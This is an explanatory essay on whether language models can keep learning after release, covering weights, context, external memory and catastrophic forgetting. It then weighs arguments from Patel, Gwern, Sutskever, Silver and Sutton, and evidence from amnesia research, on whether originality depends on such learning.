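# Can language models accumulate knowledge from experience, and does originality depend on it?

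## How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. ChatGPT and Claude are each built on one. A person who works on a hard problem for six months learns which approaches fail and why, and which odd results matter. Does a language model also end up knowing more after working on the same problem? If it doesn't, can it still produce an idea that nobody has had before? *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of lasting learning a "huge huge problem". Some critics say that originality requires such learning. The answers to both questions depend on what changes inside a model when it learns, and on when those changes stop.

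### Weights and training

The model is a neural network, a very large collection of simple units in layers, with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as large sets of these numbers plus the code that interprets and uses them. The model has no separate list of facts, so whatever it has learned, from French word order to the boiling point of ethanol, has to be stored in the weights.

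At first the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a passage and the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, puts the scale of pretraining at billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge in its weights but often needs careful prompting to produce useful output.

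So developers go on to post-training. Part of this continues the same training on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, if the model tries a mathematics problem sixteen times and three attempts reach the right answer, the update makes the steps in those three more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects a result, such as a program that tests the model's code.

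Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts and their results, whereas pretraining uses mostly text that people wrote. In that limited sense a language model already learns from experience, but the experience happens during the developer's training run, on tasks the developer picked.

### Why the weights stay fixed after release

Then the developer releases the model and normally stops adjusting its weights. *Model IDs and versioning*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, states that each model name refers to one fixed snapshot, that Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing name, and that an updated version gets a new name. Small differences in behaviour can still appear because the software around the model, such as the safety filters, does change. A user who tells the model that it did a good job does not change its weights.

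One consequence is the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Anthropic lists this date as August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8. Either model can discuss events after its cutoff only if a person or a search tool supplies the information.

The mathematics of training does not require this stop, and a developer could run the same weight-shifting procedure on every day's conversations. Developers mostly do not, and *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), attributes the prevalence of frozen models to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Another reason is that all users share the same weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these weights serve millions of users with different histories and preferences, and contain no mechanism for telling those users apart. A correction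 that is right for one accounting department could be wrong for another, but it would reach both.

Transformer notes that if every piece of feedback altered the model, malicious users could easily train it to be racist. A model that changes daily is also hard to vouch for, because its safety tests were run on earlier weights. Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, says people trust current systems because their weights are fixed: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

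### The context, and learning inside it

A frozen model's behaviour can still change a great deal, because its output depends on its context as well as its weights. The context is the text the model is working from, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or notes, and the model's own earlier steps. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls it a "working memory" and distinguishes it from training data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for roughly 2 million tokens of context, which Transformer equates to about 25 novels.

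In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a model could learn a task from text in its context, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

An analyst asks a model for a weekly sales summary, and the model counts refunded orders as sales. She tells it to exclude them, and every table it produces for the rest of the afternoon is correct. The model computes each new answer from the whole context, which still includes her instruction, but its weights don't change. When she opens a new session the next day, her instruction is no longer in the context, and the model counts refunded orders as sales again.

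The correction is available in a later conversation only if something saved it. Anthropic's tutorial *Parametric memory and context* describes a case in which a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. The tutorial calls this written memory, as opposed to the "parametric" memory in the weights. It is one form of external memory, which covers any notes, files or databases outside the weights that the system can later read back into the context. The model reads the correction again in every session, as if for the first time, though to the analyst it looks like remembering.

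The correction can be lost even within one session. In some chat products the oldest text drops out as the context fills. Others use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary that omits some of the detail. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, warn that such summaries are brittle outside text-centred fields like software engineering, because compaction can silently undo a hard-won improvement by omitting the reason for it. Length itself also causes problems. Kumari (2026), in *AI amnesia*, describes a software blog's tests of Claude Sonnet and GPT-5, in which the models became less consistent as the context grew and were more likely to miss material in the middle of a long input. The tests were informal, but the survey calls the uneven use of long contexts well documented.

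A model can also use more computation when it answers a query, either by reasoning at length first or by generating many candidate answers and choosing among them. This can improve the answer a lot, but, as Hou and colleagues observe, it usually leaves the system unchanged afterward.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose the analyst's employer wants the correction in the weights and trains the model every night on the day's work. The usual procedure measures the error on the new text and shifts the weights to reduce it. But the weights that handle sales tables also handle Portuguese, chemistry and the refusal of dangerous requests, and the nightly training doesn't measure performance on those. A shift that helps with spreadsheets can damage any of these abilities without raising the measured error. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities through new training catastrophic forgetting,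 and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

The survey's formal statement of the problem shows why it is hard to solve. Tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data and its own loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. After k tasks, the aim is to keep the sum L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ low, but the learner has full access only to the data for task k. It can work directly on only the last term, and its updates can raise or lower the earlier terms as a side effect.

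Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skill over time without losing what came before. The usual way to reduce forgetting is to mix old data in with the new, but *A Deafening Silence* (2026) notes that the original data is often inaccessible. The paper's experiments froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion weights during further training to find where forgetting occurred. It was concentrated in the numbers a model uses to score possible next tokens, specifically those for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text.

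Studies that train a model on a sequence of tasks tend to report heavy losses of existing abilities. The survey cites experiments by Luo and colleagues on models with 1 to 7 billion weights, in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as training continued. It also cites TRACE, a benchmark on which training for new tasks reduced general ability, instruction following and safety behaviour.

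However, "catastrophic" may be too strong a word for the forgetting that happens in ordinary commercial post-training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks, before and after training. They compared results question by question, because the average doesn't change if a hundred answers turn from right to wrong and a hundred others from wrong to right. They counted the share of questions that went from right to wrong and subtracted the share expected from guessing alone. For a test with k options per question, and accuracy a before training and b after, the share expected from guessing is (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b). On a four-option test where accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, that is 2% of all questions.

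Measured this way, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far below what the earlier literature suggested. Losses were higher on questions about culture and factual knowledge, and one mathematics model lost a substantial amount across many categories. Harmon and colleagues add that a newly wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge is gone, since the model may only have become worse at retrieving it.

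That is reassuring about large, planned training stages run by professional teams, which is what they measured. Nightly training on one office's spreadsheets looks much more like the sequential experiments, because the data is narrow and there are many rounds, each of which can weaken what earlier rounds taught. The employer would also get a model every morning whose safety behaviour nobody had checked yet.

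### Three places for experience, and three things that might learn

The analyst's correction could be stored in the context, in external memory or in the weights. Adding it to the context takes one sentence and works at once, but it lasts only as long as the session. External memory survives the session, and people can read and edit it, but a note there helps only if the system retrieves it at the right moment. Changing the weights takes the most resources because it requires training, and the nightly scheme shows that they are also the hardest place to make a clean change, but the model can then use the correction without looking it up. Hou and colleagues describe a steady trade-off from the weights to external memory to the context, in which writing takes fewer resources and the contents become easier to interpret, but recall becomes less stable and capacity shrinks.

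What a model picks up in its context or saves in notes can also be trained into its weights, a process called consolidation. Google researchers have proposed doing this in a scheduled offline phase, as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains.

We can ask what has learned from an experience separately from where the experience is stored. The first question rarely comes up with people, because the same person sits through the meeting, keeps the notebook and turns up for work next year. It does come up with language models, because "the model" can refer to several things.

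It can mean one running copy, the session in which the analyst typed her correction. Many copies run at the same time from identical weights, and what she tells one does not reach the others. The running copy learns in its context, and that learning ends with the session.

It can also mean the deployed system, which includes the model, its memory, its tools and any retraining its maker does. This system can learn even while the weights stay the same. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights and an external memory that stored verdicts and corrections from its past work. The agent then solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

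It can also mean the line of successive models, in which each release replaces the last. In this sense, the model learns from experience when the developer trains a new release on it. Anthropic says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and other user data that people have explicitly permitted for training. The analyst's correction, combined with everyone else's, could therefore help shape a later model's weights months afterwards, even though the copy she corrected kept nothing. ChatGPT users likewise have separate controls for memory, which carries information into their own later conversations, and for whether OpenAI can use their data to improve its models, and temporary chats are used for neither purpose.

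## The view that a model which cannot learn from its work cannot be original

### Patel's complaint

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel explained why he expected AI to transform office work more slowly than some of his podcast guests did. Patel (2025) estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show. He wanted models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, find clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the models "5/10" at these tasks, even though they are short and have text as both input and output, which is the kind of work a language model should do best.

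The model's score bothered Patel less than the fact that it never rose. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things, thinking hard about what the audience liked, and improving how they worked from day to day. He could keep rewriting the model's instructions, but this produced nothing close to the improvement he would see in an employee. Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

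Patel explains the problem by analogy with learning the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. In his analogy, each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the third. Patel says no child would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Each student represents a new session with a model, and the notes represent the prompt, which he thinks is all that an ordinary user can improve.

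Patel grants that models learn something within a session. When he replaces a bad paragraph with his own version and tells the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph can be good. But he doubts that a written summary can preserve what the model learned about his style for the next session, because that knowledge is largely tacit. Reinforcement learning could change the weights, but somebody would have to build a practice environment for every small part of the job, which his editors never needed.

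He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's essay that the difference is one of degree. He guessed that people learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example. Greenblatt also thought that some simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of chosen examples), with a bit of reinforcement learning, would probably fix the problems Patel had with his podcast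 tasks, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy feature. If he is right, Patel's problems were partly due to a feature missing from the products on sale in 2025.

Either way, the essay is about usefulness at work, which is different from originality. An editor who learns a host's taste gets better at the job without ever having an original idea. A visiting mathematician who knows nothing about how a laboratory runs can solve its problem in an afternoon.

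### From usefulness to originality

The essayist Gwern Branwen connected originality to learning from experience in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). The essay starts from another of Patel's questions, which was why no language model had made a major breakthrough, given how much these models know. Tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so Gwern thought there should have been a few breakthroughs by then, even if they are extremely rare.

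Gwern first suggests that frozen neural networks are "amnesiacs". He compares them to people with anterograde amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories of new events. As far as he is aware, nobody with this condition has ever produced a major novelty. He reasons that a model that can't learn is stuck with what it already knows and whatever lies just beyond that, so nothing it produces can be impressively novel.

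Gwern offers this explanation tentatively, saying it "may be an adequate answer all on its own". He accepts that developers freeze models by choice. He also says that models lack the background thinking people do while resting or asleep, and he proposes a daydreaming loop to supply it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related argument in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He argued that people don't fit the usual picture of artificial general intelligence either, that of a system that can do every job from the day of its release. A person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and relies on continual learning to acquire it. So he imagines a future superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet and goes out to learn to be a programmer or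 a doctor.

These remarks support Patel on the importance of learning at work, but Sutskever thinks the deeper fault is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one situation carries over poorly to others. He compares a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both he and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like a more extreme version of the first. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling up current methods would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

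If Sutskever is right, continual learning alone would have limited benefits. Even if a developer updated a model's weights every night, the model would still learn narrow lessons from each day's work.

### The argument as premises

Put together, the objection runs like this:

1. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it.
2. A model with fixed weights does not accumulate knowledge from its work. (This premise is about accumulation.)
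3. A thinker that does not accumulate knowledge cannot get far beyond what it knew at the start. (This premise links accumulation to novelty.)
4. An idea close to what was already known is not a major novelty. (This premise is about novelty.)
5. Therefore a language model, as people now use it, cannot produce a major novelty.

Patel's experience with his transcripts bears only on premise 2. Someone could accept everything he reports and still think a model might have a new idea within a single session, using knowledge from its training. The objection depends on premise 3 to rule that out, and Gwern's evidence for that premise is the record of people with amnesia.

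Premise 4 also has a weakness, because "close to what was already known" can refer either to a result or to the ingredients used to reach it. The steps of a proof may all come from textbooks even though the theorem they prove surprises everyone.

### How surprising is the missing amnesic genius?

Gwern's observation may well be correct, but major novelties and severe amnesia are both rare, so we should expect very few people with severe amnesia to have produced a major novelty even if amnesia did not harm originality.

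A rough calculation suggests that too few people with amnesia have been studied to show whether it prevents major original work. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* (Gregory, McCloskey and Landau, 2014) cites a review by Lah and Miller of fifty years of research on the loss of old memories after temporal lobe damage, which covered 90 patients. If one adult in 10,000 produces a major novelty at some point in life, which is a generous estimate, and amnesia makes no difference to this, the chance of finding no such person among 90 patients is (1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁰, or about 99%. With a hundred times as many patients, it would still be about 41%.

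So we would expect to find no amnesic Darwin on either view. Gwern's claim covers all of history and not only the patients in one review, which strengthens it somewhat. But severe amnesia usually ends a person's career and independence, so few patients get to run a laboratory or finish a treatise. To learn whether amnesia damages originality, we have to look at what patients can do when given a creative task.

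### What amnesia does to imagination

Much of the research concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. In the 1950s, surgeons removed tissue from this region on both sides of the brain in an epileptic patient known as HM. His seizures became much less frequent, but he could no longer form new memories of everyday events. The review *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* recounts that when someone asked HM in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial".

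*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) was the first formal test of whether such patients can imagine something new. The researchers compared five men who had amnesia and hippocampal damage with ten healthy men of similar age, education and verbal IQ. Each man imagined ten scenes from short spoken cues and described them in as much detail as he could. Seven were ordinary settings, such as a beach, a museum or a pub, and three were possible events in his own future, such as the coming weekend. The researchers told the men to imagine something new and not to describe real memories.

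The researchers scored the richness of each description from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. The patients mentioned fewer objects, sensations, thoughts and positions in space, and they tended to report separate images, while the healthy men reported a whole scene. One limitation is that the main scorer knew who was a patient, but a second scorer who didn't know gave similar marks to a sample of the descriptions.

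People who couldn't form new memories also turned out to be poor at imagining new things, but this supports Gwern less than it first seems to, because the test had very little to do with accumulation. Each scene took one short session, a card on the desk reminded the men of the task, and the examiner checked that they hadn't forgotten the instructions or what they had already described. The patients also showed no sign of repeating themselves, as they might have if they were losing track. The researchers gave one patient photographs, sounds and smells so that he had less to retrieve from memory, and his scores did not improve.

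Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus helps to bind details into a coherent scene, whether remembered or invented. On that account, the injury stopped new memories from lasting and also weakened the patients' ability to put a scene together in the moment. A frozen model shares the first problem, but fixing its weights does not cause the second, because the model still produces sentences the same way it did at the end of training.

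One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as his matched controls. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) reports that he had dense amnesia and had lost half the volume of both hippocampi. His case suggests that a person can have a severe memory disorder and an intact imagination. But P01 could still learn new facts, and brain scans showed activity in his remaining hippocampal tissue when he did so. A defender of the objection could reply that the one patient who imagined normally could also still accumulate some knowledge, and that a single case can't settle whether his imagination depended on that ability.

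*The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, a 2014 review, cites several studies in which amnesic patients described imagined events in a fragmented way. However, *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* found the ability to imagine events intact in one person with amnesia, and it notes that other researchers dispute the 2007 result.

### What amnesia does to creative thinking

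Imagining a beach is a modest kind of creativity. Duff, Kurczek and colleagues (2013) tested creativity more directly in *Hippocampal amnesia disrupts creative thinking*. They gave the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used set of exercises with national norms, to five patients with hippocampal damage and ten healthy people matched to them for age, sex, handedness and education. In the verbal part, participants listed such things as unusual uses for a cardboard box or consequences of an improbable event. In the other part, they made drawings out of incomplete shapes. A co-author, Rubin (2013), gives the full results in *Cognitive neuroscience methodologies provide insight into medial temporal lobe contributions to perception*.

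The patients averaged 57.0 on the verbal part and 74.6 on the drawings, while the comparison group averaged 101.7 and 101.8. The patients' verbal average was at about the 3rd percentile nationally, although they all had normal IQs. One healthy participant came up with 26 uses for cardboard boxes, including a suit of armour, while the matched patient came up with two, which were recycling the boxes and making a fort. Given an oval to build a picture around, one healthy participant drew Tiger Woods and his caddy on a golf course, and a patient drew a chicken sitting on an egg.

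The gap is large, but it may not be entirely a difference in originality. The test counts statistically infrequent ideas, so anyone who gives two answers can have at most two original ones. Three of the five patients also scored very low on a standard exercise in which people list words that begin with a given letter, which suggests a general difficulty in producing many responses. Rubin doubts that this is the whole explanation, because one of those three had the highest creativity scores of all the patients. That patient reached the 42nd percentile on the drawings, close to average.

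More importantly for Gwern's argument, each exercise lasted only five to ten minutes, and the instructions and materials stayed in view throughout. The patients' inability to accumulate knowledge over weeks therefore can't explain why they did badly. Rubin attributes the deficit to the hippocampus's role in combining existing ideas quickly and flexibly.

*Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reports a contrary result that this explanation must also account for. On two tasks that involved working out how events might have gone differently, patients performed about as well as healthy controls, apart from some subtle differences. They could take an episode apart, add new elements, recombine them and change the order of events. So amnesia appears to impair some kinds of invention within a session and leave others mostly intact.

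### An artist who lost her memory

Few of the patients in these studies were already doing creative work at a high level when they developed amnesia, but Lonni Sue Johnson was. She was a professional illustrator who drew covers for the *New Yorker*, and she also played the viola and flew her own planes. In December 2007, at 57, she contracted a viral infection of the brain that destroyed nearly all of her hippocampus on both sides.

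When Gregory and colleagues tested her, she could copy a complicated figure almost perfectly, but she scored 0 out of 36 when they asked her to draw it from memory ten minutes later. In 90 minutes of interviews she didn't recall a single specific episode from her life, and she was unsure whether she had ever been married, though her marriage had lasted about ten years.

But she kept making new art. Her drawings were still recognisably hers, and many combined pictures with word puzzles, which her earlier work had not done. She could also sight-read unfamiliar viola music well and improvise in a style that suited the piece.

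In Patel's saxophone story, the written instructions fail because every student is a beginner. Johnson had practised the viola for decades, so she could perform well from a page of notes she had never seen, and it made no difference to her playing that she would soon forget the page. A released language model has also had a great deal of training, so whether written instructions work for it should depend on whether that training included the underlying skill. Patel's experience suggests that the training did not include his own taste in podcast clips.

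Medical Xpress (2016) reported on later tests in which Johnson answered questions about how to perform skilled activities, such as removing excess paint from a watercolour. She scored nearly as high as experts in art and driving, though she hadn't driven or painted watercolours since her illness.

Her case is only a partial reply to Gwern. Nobody has claimed that her later drawings are a major novelty. The radio station KETR, reporting on an exhibition of her work from before and after the illness, described the later pieces as "simpler, almost childlike". Her illness also damaged areas outside the hippocampus and took away much of her knowledge of famous paintings and music, so we can't attribute the change in her art to the lack of new memories alone. Her case does show that a person can lose nearly all ability to remember new events and still use skills acquired earlier to make things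 that didn't exist before.

### Years of preparation

Other research seems to support the objection. The psychologist John Hayes found that hardly any well-known composers wrote their first notable work before about ten years of serious involvement with music. Dean Keith Simonton, who also studied classical composers, found that the time varied considerably among them. Still, major creative work generally comes after long learning. If people need a decade, it may seem odd to expect originality from a model that can't retain what it learns from its work.

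One reply is that a model has already done its preparation when the developer releases it. In the November 2025 interview, Patel suggested that pretraining is rather like getting 10,000 hours of practice without having to do it, because the relevant material is already somewhere in the data.

Sutskever doubted the comparison, saying he didn't think pretraining has a human analogue. He said its main strengths are that it uses so much data and that developers don't have to choose the data carefully. A 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of that data and knows much less, but in his view knows it more deeply and wouldn't make some of the mistakes models make. Ten years of piano practice also consist largely of attempts and corrections, which a model gets only from reinforcement learning.

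These are good reasons to doubt that a model's preparation is as deep as a composer's. They don't show that learning has to continue after the preparation is over, which premise 3 requires. We can't test that with the career studies, because the composers never stopped learning. The right test case would be someone who trained for ten years and then lost the ability to learn, and Johnson is about the closest human case we have.

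### How far the comparison with amnesia holds

A frozen model has two advantages over the patients. The brain studies suggest that fixing the weights doesn't disturb the process that combines ideas within a session. A model also retains far more within a session. Johnson did very badly on every test that required her to retain information for more than a few seconds, while a model can use whatever is in its context, including its earlier failed attempts.

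In another respect the model is worse off than HM, because a frozen model can't gradually improve through practice. HM could still learn new skills, as Rubin notes, even though he formed virtually no new memories of events. Amnesia of this kind mostly spares what people learn through practice, which is what Patel wanted from his models and didn't get.

The comparison holds best for long projects. A chemist who has run three hundred failed reactions over two years might develop a feel for which reactions are worth trying. If she lost her memory each night, she would spend much of every day rediscovering failures. A laboratory notebook would help her a lot, but less with the hunches she had never put into words. A model would have similar trouble, which would get worse as the record outgrew its context.

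This supports a narrower version of premise 3, that a thinker unable to accumulate knowledge can't reach ideas that take more learning than one session and its notes can hold. This version is plausible, and the studies of amnesia give no reason to reject it. But Gwern's conclusion follows only if every major novelty takes that much learning, and the human evidence doesn't establish this. The amount probably differs between fields. A chemist may have to wait months for the results that matter, whereas a mathematician sometimes has everything the proof requires at the start.

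## The view that new knowledge must come from a system's own experience

When the chemist gets her results, she learns something that no library contains. David Silver and Richard Sutton think language models are missing this kind of information. In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that knowledge beyond what people already have must come from a system's own experience, meaning data produced by its actions and their observed results. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind.

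In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that imitating people has given language models a very wide range of abilities, from writing poetry to solving physics problems. But they expect imitation alone to produce little more than competence, for two reasons. Developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs also lie outside what people currently understand, so they "cannot be captured by existing human data".

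Their remedy is for the system to generate data by trying things and observing what happens. Practice material produced by a fixed method would soon become too easy, whereas experience gets harder as the learner improves. Their example from mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, software that accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

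### Four features of a system that learns from experience

Silver and Sutton want such a system to learn from a long stream of experience rather than from separate short conversations. They imagine a health assistant that would follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, change its advice as results came in, and sometimes accept a short-term setback for a later benefit.

The system would also act in the world and observe it directly, whereas a chatbot mostly exchanges text with a person. The system might run code, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

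The system's rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from the consequences of its actions. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is predicting how the cake will taste, while someone who bakes the cake and eats it is scoring the result. A person's opinion can therefore be a grounded reward if it is based on what happened.

Finally, the system would not have to reason the way humans do. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they say AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. They also suggest a world model, a learned component that predicts the effects of an action. The health assistant could use one to estimate how a gym would affect the user's heart rate and sleep before recommending it.

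### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The main evidence for this view comes from board games. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its network had first learned to predict human players' moves by training on records of their games, then improved by playing against versions of itself.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators first took it for a mistake. DeepMind said the program had calculated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. Much later in the game, the stone turned out to be well placed. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, some of AlphaGo's moves didn't fit conventional aims such as taking territory, and their purpose often became clear only later.

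In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and the rules, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. For each position, the network produces a probability p for every legal move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then looks ahead through likely continuations, which gives it a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result, z. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training reduces

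(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the legal moves. The first part penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, that part is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second part pulls the network's first guess about a move towards what the program found by looking ahead.

The formula doesn't include anyone's opinion of a move. This is possible because the rules of Go determine which board follows each move and, by a count at the end, who has won. A computer can therefore play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Silver and Sutton call such games closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and they concede that the agents of that period never moved on to open-ended problems in the real world.

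Sutton and Silver credit AlphaZero with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play both games. Beginners at chess learn that a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, as Quanta Magazine explains, but AlphaZero started without any such values. Sutton, who plays chess, admires how it gives up pieces for a better position, even when the benefit comes much later.

It is harder to say whether the human games had been holding AlphaGo back. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said AlphaZero was better because it dropped human knowledge. Patel pointed out that the architecture had changed too. DeepMind had run a closer comparison in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same kind of network and learning method but had started from human games. It also used some hand-designed features, so the human games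 weren't the only difference, but the result does favour Sutton's view.

Still, the famous 37th move came from AlphaGo, which had begun by imitating people. Starting from human data may have made it somewhat weaker, but didn't limit it to moves people would make, because its later training rewarded winning.

### Lasting learning and the source of data

AlphaZero also shows how this argument differs from Patel's. All its training data came from its own play, but it stopped learning when training ended and played its matches with fixed weights. An opponent who found a weakness could have tried to exploit it again in a later match. Patel's complaint about his transcript tool would therefore also apply to AlphaZero.

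Conversely, suppose a developer retrains a model every night on the day's new scientific papers and its users' corrections, and solves the problem of forgetting. The model would accumulate knowledge for years, but all of it would come from what people had written, and the model would never have tested an idea of its own. It would therefore meet Patel's requirement but not Silver and Sutton's.

Their demand for long streams of experience overlaps with his complaint, since a system that forgets everything after each conversation can't pursue a goal for months. A good external memory might meet that demand, but it wouldn't change where the data comes from.

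So Silver and Sutton link learning to originality differently from Gwern. He thinks a system needs to retain what it learns in order to get far from its starting point, while they think it needs data that people didn't supply.

### Sutton's case against starting from language models

The essay allows a role for language models. Silver and Sutton hope to combine AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the range of tasks that human data made possible. Five months later, Sutton was more critical, telling Patel that language models start "in the wrong place".

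Sutton's reason is that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it does something. When an animal's prediction turns out wrong, it can learn from the surprise. In ordinary conversation, he argues, a model gets no feedback about what the right thing to say was, so it has no ground truth to learn from.

Patel replied that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton insisted that models make no changes in response to unexpected events. This is hard to reconcile with a footnote in his own essay, which says that learning by trial and error can happen "by any means", including adaptation within the context. By that definition, a frozen model that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the code has learned from experience.

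Patel also asked about the models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because finding a proof is closer to computation and planning, and a model can have that as a goal, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This is a large concession, because new theorems are the first example of out-of-reach knowledge in his essay with Silver.

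He agrees with Patel about ordinary work. He says the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so it will have to learn about its particular clients and colleagues as it works, and he would store that knowledge in the system's weights. His talk *The Oak Architecture*, given at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, outlines a design in which every component learns continually.

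Patel's best counterexample was seal hunting. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that no individual could work out by reasoning how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps improve a step or two. Sutton accepted this but called copying a small layer on top of trial and error. But a scientist learns nearly everything she knows from other people and tests very little of it herself, even if copying is a small part of how a squirrel learns.

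Sutton also said that researchers have no good automatic methods for making what a system learns in one situation carry over well to another. He acknowledged that his own approach has this weakness, and Sutskever has the same complaint about language models.

### Silver's company

Silver left DeepMind and is now testing the strong version of this view. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Writing for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The plan goes further than AlphaProof, which began with human proofs. Lightspeed, another investor, repeats in *Ineffable Intelligence*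 the hope of reaching theorems that nobody has proved.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. It then chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Four of the six senior hires Kahn reported in September had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Kahn's article mentions no experimental results, and the company declined to comment beyond confirming the hires. So far, Ineffable has shown that investors find the argument convincing, but not that the argument is right.

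### Absent from the data, or out of reach?

The essay's claim about theorems has a gap. A theorem that nobody has proved is missing from the record of human proofs, but that doesn't show that a model trained on the record can't prove it.

Deduction regularly produces statements that weren't in the data. The product of two random 40-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared in print, but anyone who knows long multiplication can work it out. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and mathematicians have been deriving new theorems from them for well over a century. Recombination also regularly produces new statements, as when someone connects two published findings that nobody had read together.

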